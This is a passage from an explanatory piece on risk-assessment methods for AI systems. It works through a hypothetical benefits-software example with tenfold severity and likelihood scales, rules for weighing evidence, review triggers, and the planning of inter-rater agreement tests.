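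Clearer scenarios seem to help assessors agree. The physicists in *Application of an updated severity‐based FMEA approach to Radiation Therapy QA* had interpreted the same failures differently. After they met and rewrote the failures as concrete examples, their scores varied less. The meeting may also have brought their scores closer in other ways, so the rewriting may not explain the whole change. Even so, the result supports describing each threat in detail, as in the payment study.

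Part of the disagreement between hospitals reflects real differences between them. In *A bi-institutional multi-disciplinary failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA)*, a corrupted spreadsheet for calculating treatment times ranked first at one institution and 15th at another, which had additional checks. The raters were supposed to ignore existing checks but may have counted them anyway. Australia's severity descriptions can lead to the same confusion between inherent and residual risk. Pooling results from many hospitals is even harder. *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy* found that studies used different scales and definitions, and it advises against using the scores it collected for any analysis.

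A team can also agree on scores that don't match what happens on the wards. *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* compared teams' scores for the use of two antibiotics with a hospital trust's incident reports and found no significant correlation. Incident reports are an imperfect standard because staff don't report everything. But the teams had also left missed doses off their lists, the failures that staff reported most often.

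## A sample method built step by step

The method below, written for the benefits software, combines a fixed period for likelihood, numerical levels on both scales and a published test of agreement. None of the methods described so far has all three. The method is an illustration with invented error rates and limits, and nobody has used it.

### One scenario over one year

The agency starts by defining a harm scenario clearly enough that two strangers would count cases the same way. In this scenario, the software wrongly flags a valid claim, a caseworker approves the flag, and the claimant gets no benefit for six weeks, until an appeal succeeds. The agency counts cases over 12 months, and each stopped claim counts once. Payments that stop because of a technical fault belong to a separate scenario.

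Suppliers usually report a rate per claim, so the agency has to convert it to a yearly count. Even one wrongful stop per 100,000 claims means 20 a year when the agency handles 2 million claims. The earlier examples with caseworker checks used a rate of ten per 100,000, which means 200 a year. The agency records both the rate and the yearly count. The count shows how much harm to expect, and the rate allows a fair comparison with last year if the number of claims changes.

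A yearly count can hide a high error rate in a small group, so the agency also sets a limit of 50 wrongful stops per 100,000 claims for any group it can identify. In the recession example, people with several employers exceeded this limit at launch, with a rate of 55 per 100,000.

### Scales that rise tenfold

Likelihood is the expected number of events a year. Severity is the total number of days without income that one event causes across everyone it affects. Each level starts at ten times the starting value of the previous one.

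| Level | Likelihood: events a year | Same rate per 100,000 claims | Severity: days without income per event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 0.0005 to 0.005 | 1 to 10 |
| 2 | 0.1 to 1 | 0.005 to 0.05 | 10 to 100 |
| 3 | 1 to 10 | 0.05 to 0.5 | 100 to 1,000 |
| 4 | 10 to 100 | 0.5 to 5 | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| 5 | 100 to 1,000 | 5 to 50 | 10,000 to 100,000 |
| 6 | 1,000 to 10,000 | 50 to 500 | 100,000 to 1 million |
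| 7 | 10,000 to 100,000 | 500 to 5,000 | 1 million to 10 million |

A value on a boundary goes in the higher level. The rating is the sum of the two levels:

| Scenario | Events a year | Days per event | Rating | Expected days lost a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every flag stops a payment | 20,000 | 42 | 7 + 2 = 9 | 840,000 |
| Caseworkers check flags | 200 | 42 | 5 + 2 = 7 | 8,400 |
| One wrongful stop per 100,000 claims | 20 | 42 | 4 + 2 = 6 | 840 |
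| A faulty update stops 200,000 payments for four days | 0.04 | 800,000 | 1 + 6 = 7 | 32,000 |

Adding the levels works because one step on either scale multiplies the expected harm by about ten. If a risk moves up one level in likelihood and down one in severity, its expected harm stays roughly the same, and so does its total. Adding levels therefore corresponds to multiplying likelihood by severity, which is the principle behind Levine's logarithmic scales for risk matrices.

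Ordinary ordinal levels don't have this property. Suppose "slight", "moderate" and "serious" meant 1, 2 and 200 lost days, and an officer numbered them 1, 2 and 3. Ten serious events a year (4 + 3) and 100 moderate ones (5 + 2) would both score 7, but the serious events would cause 2,000 lost days and the moderate ones only 200.

Tenfold levels are still coarse. A total of 7 covers anything from 1,000 to 100,000 lost days a year, so the faulty update and the wrongful stops get the same rating even though one causes almost four times as many lost days as the other. The agency should use the total to make the decision and the underlying numbers to rank risks, which also avoids some of the errors that risk matrices cause at their boundaries.

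The agency sets these acceptance limits in advance:

- **6 or less:** use the software.
- **7:** use it with conditions, namely a named senior approver and an audit every three months.
- **8 or more:** do not use it until new safeguards bring the rating down.

### Harm that nobody can undo

Counting days treats a one-day wait for 42 people as equal in harm to a 42-day wait for one person. Few people would accept that, mainly because someone who waits a long time can lose their home or their health. The agency therefore counts irreversible harm separately and allows less than one expected case a year, whatever the total rating.

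Suppose 2% of wrongful stops lead to the loss of a home. With 200 wrongful stops a year, four households would lose their homes, so the software would fail this test even though its rating of 7 would allow it to run. If the agency paid rent directly to landlords during an appeal, and this cut the share to 0.2%, the expected number would fall to 0.4 a year. The claimants would still lack the rest of their income for six weeks, so the severity level would stay the same.

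### Ranking harms without measuring them

Some harms have no natural unit, such as the humiliation of a false accusation of fraud. In *AI Harmonics*, Vei, Giudici and colleagues (2025) propose a method for such cases that needs only the order of the severity levels. They point out that people may agree that financial loss is worse than inconvenience and less bad than bodily harm, but disagree about how much.

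They used 816 expert annotations of incidents from AIAAIC, a public collection of incidents involving AI and algorithms. For illustration, they ranked nine groups of people by how serious it is when AI harms them, from artists at the bottom to the general public at the top. They then scored each type of harm from 0 to 1, with a higher score if more of its annotations concerned groups near the top. Political and economic harm scored highest, at 0.85, and financial and business harm lowest, at 0.51.

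The score implicitly treats every step between levels as equal, because it is the average rank minus 0.5, divided by the number of ranks. With three levels, a type of harm scores 0.5 if all its cases are in the middle, and also if half are at the bottom and half at the top. If the levels stood for 1, 10 and 100 days, the average harm would be 10 days for the first type and about 50 for the second.

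The ranking of the groups also affects the scores. Vei and colleagues found that a few random swaps between neighbouring groups barely changed the order of the harm types, but under the most extreme rankings, the score for political and economic harm ranged from 0.13 to 0.86. The score leaves out the number of incidents. For the benefits software, a similar ranking of harms could help the agency decide which unmeasurable harms to discuss first, but the agency shouldn't add ranks to the totals above.

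### Ranking the evidence for likelihood

Assessors often disagree because they trust different evidence, so the method fixes an order:

| Priority | Source | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operating data on the current version, with random audits | It arrives after people have been exposed to the risk |
| 2 | Tests on new, representative claims, with real caseworkers | People may behave differently in a test |
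| 3 | Separate estimates from several experts | Estimates can differ more than tenfold |
| 4 | Counts from incident databases | They don't show how often people used the systems |

An assessor may depart from this order but must explain why in writing. For instance, a large recent test deserves more weight than an audit of 50 claims.

Operating data comes first because it can show what happened at each step. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that developers and deployers can collect comprehensive data on their own systems, whereas public databases lack activity logs and details of the systems involved. But outsiders can't check data that stays inside the company, so the agency needs a contractual right to inspect the supplier's records.

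Incident databases are more useful for finding scenarios than for estimating likelihood. They rely on media coverage and over-represent large, English-speaking AI companies, according to *Whose Risks Count?* (2026). *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, adds that the databases favour sudden, alarming events over harm that builds up slowly. A claimant who falls behind on rent will probably never appear in any of them. Counts can also be too high. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) explains that the OECD's incident monitor groups news articles within a four-day window, so later coverage of the same incident can create a new entry.

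### Incident counts without numbers of uses

*CORTEX* (Muhammad, Yow and colleagues, 2025) bases likelihood on incident counts. It sorts more than 1,200 entries in the AI Incident Database into 29 kinds of failure and gives each kind a likelihood from 0 to 5, according to how its count ranks against the others. The method multiplies this likelihood by an impact score, applies a nonlinear function to the product, and combines the result with scores for the system's context, such as how exposed the system is to the public.

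To estimate likelihood, assessors need the number of uses as well as the number of incidents. Suppose a popular chatbot causes 60 reported incidents in 6 billion uses, and a hospital tool causes three in 3,000. The chatbot has 20 times as many incidents, but the hospital tool is 100,000 times as likely to cause one each time someone uses it.

Muhammad and colleagues' results include a similar distortion. "Feedback loop abuse" has an impact of 4 out of 5, but its likelihood is 0 because the database contained only three such incidents, so the product of the two is also 0. Deployment drift, which caused the sixfold rise in wrongful stops in the recession example, gets a likelihood of 2 based on 13 incidents. A lack of monitoring gets 1, although organisations that don't monitor their systems are the least likely to notice and report harm.

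The context scores keep the final result above zero. In the paper's example of a general-purpose assistant, feedback loop abuse still scores 0.438, and the highest of the 29 scores is only 0.770. Muhammad and colleagues intend the curve to make dangerous combinations stand out, but it flattens toward the top, which also narrows the gaps between serious risks. Raising the product from 5 to 10 adds 0.25 to the curve's value, while raising it from 20 to 25 adds only 0.04.

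### Weak benchmarks as evidence

Test results deserve their high priority only if the test is sound. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* examined 26 language model benchmarks and listed 57 ways they could mislead a decision-maker and 196 ways to reduce those risks. Its scoring method, BenchRisk, scores each benchmark out of 100 on each of five qualities.

The benchmarks were weakest on longevity, which is how well a benchmark stays informative as developers learn its contents. One scored 75, another scored 52, and the other 24 scored 28 or less. Most had published their questions, which helps other researchers repeat the work but also lets developers train on the answers. Sixteen of the 26 had also done nothing to address the problem of a task being too broad for the test to cover. The highest-scoring benchmark shares an author with BenchRisk, so an outside review of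 that score would be useful.

The benefits software could have the same problem. If the supplier runs its model on the same 10,000 test claims after every change and keeps the changes that raise the score, the measured error rate will fall faster than the real one. The agency should hold back a set of recent claims that the supplier never sees and replace it after each use. If the supplier can offer only results from claims it has already used, assessors should give those results no more weight than an expert's estimate.

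### Rules for missing evidence

An assessor who has no evidence might choose a low level because nothing has gone wrong yet. Four rules prevent this:

1. **Use the highest level that the evidence doesn't rule out.** If a trial of 10,000 claims produces no wrongful stops, the true rate could still be about three in 10,000 at 95% confidence, or 600 a year, so likelihood is level 5. Level 4 would take about 60,000 claims without a wrongful stop.
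2. **Give no credit for an untested safeguard,** even if a procedure manual describes it.
3. **If there are no data at all, collect separate estimates.** At least three people each give a low, a best and a high figure, and the agency uses the median of the high figures, since the highest one would tend to rise with the size of the team.
4. **Give each gap an owner and a deadline.** If the deadline passes without new evidence, the approval lapses.

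These rules will sometimes delay a safe system. The delay is acceptable here because the agency can keep paying claimants while it collects evidence. An agency choosing between a new system with uncertain risks and a harmful old one should rate both.

### Review triggers by stage

The law may require a new assessment after certain changes, but the agency also needs triggers that staff can check without legal advice:

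| Stage | Trigger | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Inception | Someone proposes a new use or a new type of benefit | Write new scenarios before design starts |
| Design and development | The supplier adds a data source or changes its definition of fraud | Estimate error rates again for each group |
| Verification and validation | The upper estimate of wrongful stops enters a higher level | Delay the launch and rate again |
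| Deployment | Caseworkers spend less than two minutes on a typical flag | Remove the credit for their checks until a new test |
| Operation and monitoring | An audit finds more than 50 wrongful stops per 100,000 claims, or anyone suffers irreversible harm | Keep all payments going and rate again within five days |
| Continuous validation | The supplier has a new model version, or a group's share of claims moves by ten percentage points | Rate the new version before it handles live claims, or the shift within a month |
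| Re-evaluation | Twelve months have passed since the last full assessment | Repeat every step, including the search for scenarios |
| Retirement | The agency sets a date to switch the software off | Resolve open flags and rate the replacement |

Suppose the agency has fixed the high error rate for people with several employers, arranged the rent payments and launched the software with a rating of 7. The supplier then offers an update that cuts wrong flags from 1% of claims to 0.8% and adds a fluent written explanation to each flag.

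The new version triggers a review. To test the caseworkers, the agency adds 500 flags it knows are wrong to their queue and makes sure the test doesn't affect any payments. Caseworkers approved five of 500 such flags before the update and now approve 40, apparently because the explanations are convincing.

| | Before the update | With the update | With explanations hidden at first |
|---|---|---|---|
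| Wrong flags a year | 20,000 | 16,000 | 16,000 |
| Test flags wrongly approved | 5 of 500 | 40 of 500 | 5 of 500 |
| Wrongful stops a year, best estimate | 200 | 1,280 | 160 |
| Wrongful stops a year, upper estimate | about 460 | about 1,700 | about 370 |
| Rating from the upper estimate | 5 + 2 = 7 | 6 + 2 = 8 | 5 + 2 = 7 |
| Homes lost a year, upper estimate | 0.9 | 3.4 | 0.7 |
| Decision | Use with conditions | Do not use | Use with conditions |

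The update makes the model more accurate but the whole system more dangerous. The last column covers a version in which caseworkers see the explanation only after recording their own view. Assessors who looked at the model alone would have approved the update without this change.

### Planning the agreement test

The agency can't know whether other assessors would reach these ratings until it tests them. It writes the plan before anyone rates anything, so that nobody can choose a flattering statistic afterwards:

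1. Write 80 scenarios, each with a file of evidence. They cover every level of both scales, and by the designers' own ratings 28 lead to "use", 28 to "use with conditions" and 24 to "do not use".
2. Choose eight assessors at random from the staff who will use the method. Nobody who designed it takes part.
3. Train them on ten practice scenarios, discuss the answers and leave these out of the results.
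4. Have each assessor rate all 80 scenarios alone, in a different order, with a written reason for each level.
5. Compare the results with pass marks for two statistics.

The test must show that kappa with quadratic weights, calculated on the three decisions, is above 0.70. It must also show that the average pair of assessors agrees more than 80% of the time on whether the agency may use the software at all. The agency needs both statistics because, as the 2026 experiments showed, a weighted statistic can be high even when assessors often choose different levels.

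*A comprehensive guide to study the agreement and reliability of multi-observer ordinal data* (Vanbelle, Engelhart and Blix, 2024) likewise recommends that agreement studies report one statistic corrected for chance and one uncorrected. It advises against standard tables that label a kappa "fair" or "substantial". The pass marks here are therefore judgments made for this decision, and an agency with more at stake should set higher ones.

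An agreement score just above the pass mark isn't enough to pass a method, because sampling error could account for the margin. *Agreement Coefficients and Statistical Inference* discusses a measured value of 0.75 against a threshold of 0.70. If the standard error were 0.05, a method with a true value of exactly 0.70 would still score at least 0.75 about 16% of the time. Gwet (2018), in *An Evaluation of the Impact of Design*, compares two studies that both measured 0.67. With a standard error of 0.04, the probability that the true value is above 0.6 is 96%, but with a standard error of 0.15 it is only 67%.

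### How many scenarios and assessors

For two assessors, *CATEKAPPA* (2026), a tool for planning agreement tests, uses this formula:

**N ≥ [(z₁₋α × τ(κ₀) + z₁₋β × τ(κ₁)) ÷ (κ₁ − κ₀)]²**

N is the number of scenarios, κ₀ is the pass mark and κ₁ is the agreement the designers expect. The two z values set the risks of wrongly passing or wrongly failing the method, and τ depends on how the ratings are distributed. With two equally common levels, a pass mark of 0.70, an expected kappa of 0.80, a 5% risk of wrongly passing the method and a 20% risk of wrongly failing it, two assessors would need to rate about 280 scenarios. If the designers expected a kappa of only 0.75, the assessors would need about 1,200, because halving the gap between κ₀ and κ₁ roughly quadruples N.

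Adding assessors is usually easier than writing hundreds of scenarios. In simulations with a three-level scale, Vanbelle and colleagues found that seven assessors and 70 cases were generally enough to test a quadratic kappa of 0.80 against a pass mark of 0.70. For yes-or-no ratings, Vanbelle, Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, calculate that if agreement is really 85%, showing that it is above 80% takes 78 cases with seven assessors or 68 with eight.

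Eight assessors and 80 scenarios therefore satisfy both calculations, even if one assessor drops out. At ten minutes a scenario, each assessor would need about 13 hours. The published figures assume a slightly different mix of cases, so the agency should repeat the calculations with its own mix.

A more precise estimate would need many more observations. *Sample size calculation for data reliability and diagnostic performance* gives an example in which estimating a kappa of 0.70 with a precision of 0.05 requires 784.

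The mix of scenarios matters as much as their number. *Inter-rater agreement of CDC criteria and ASEPSIS score*, a study of wound infections after caesarean sections, had a planned sample of 102 patients and three raters, with severe infections expected in only 1% of patients. That sample would contain about one severe case, too few to show whether raters can recognise one. The agency therefore includes 24 scenarios that should lead to "do not use". However, the resulting kappa describes this balanced set and may not match the kappa for the agency's everyday cases.

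The eight assessors are also a sample, because the agency wants to know about all its officers. Gwet accounts for this by adding a separate term to the uncertainty, and researchers can calculate that term by leaving out each assessor in turn. If the result changes a lot when one assessor is left out, eight are too few to support a claim about the agency's other officers.

### Diagnosing disagreements and testing again

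Average agreement can hide one unusual assessor. In an example from Vanbelle and colleagues' 2025 guide, five obstetricians classify 20 recordings of babies' heart rates as normal or abnormal. On average, two doctors agree on 73% of the recordings. One doctor calls 60% of them abnormal, while the others range from 30% to 45%. Without that doctor, average agreement rises to 88%. The agency should therefore check agreement between every pair of assessors, but keep the unusual one in the main result because similar officers will also use the method.

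The agency should also calculate agreement on "do not use" alone. To do this, it doubles the number of scenarios that both assessors rejected and divides the result by the number each rejected, added together. If one assessor rejects 20 scenarios, another rejects 30 and 15 of these are the same, this agreement is 60% (30 ÷ 50), even though they agree on 75% of all 80 decisions about whether to use the software.

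Researchers then read the written reasons to find the cause of each disagreement, and revise the scenario, the definition of a level or the priority list to address it. If assessors simply made mistakes, the researchers simplify the form. When five reviewers used BenchRisk to score the same benchmark separately, they all agreed on 117 of 196 items, with a kappa of 0.53. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* attributes most of the disagreements to reviewers' errors and to subjective judgments, which need different remedies.

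After revising the method, the agency tests it against the same pass marks, using 80 new scenarios and new assessors. It replaces both because the old assessors would remember the discussion and the revised wording would suit the old scenarios especially well.

### Testing the search for scenarios, repeatability and validity

Everyone in the main test receives the same scenarios, so the agency separately tests whether different teams identify similar ones. It gives two other teams a description of the software, and each team lists the ways the software could cause harm. Two people who don't know which team wrote which list then match the scenarios across the lists.

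Suppose one team lists 20 scenarios, the other lists 16, and 12 match. Together they have found 24, half of which are on both lists. If the teams searched independently, the estimated total is about 27 (20 × 16 ÷ 12), which suggests that about three scenarios are on neither list. The number missed is probably higher, because teams with similar training tend to overlook the same harms. A third team, made up of claimants and housing advisers, would help to find them.

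To check repeatability, the agency sends the eight assessors 20 of the original scenarios three months later, with identical evidence but in a new order and without their earlier answers. If assessors often change their own ratings, rewriting the scales is a better first step than recruiting more assessors. Twenty scenarios give only a rough estimate for each person, but the 160 pairs of ratings together should reveal a serious problem.

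Checking whether the ratings are valid requires comparing them with real outcomes. The agency can start before launch by including 20 scenarios from older systems whose error rates auditors have since measured. Assessors see only the evidence that existed before those systems went live. If they choose level 4 and the audits found 400 wrongful stops a year, their rating was one level too low, even if they all agreed.

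Once the benefits software is running, the agency compares its forecast with random audits every three months. It should check both the size and the direction of the errors. If a method is equally likely to forecast too high or too low, and its errors are independent, the chance that five forecasts in a row are too low is about 3%. If this happens, the agency should raise its likelihood ratings by one level until it finds the cause.
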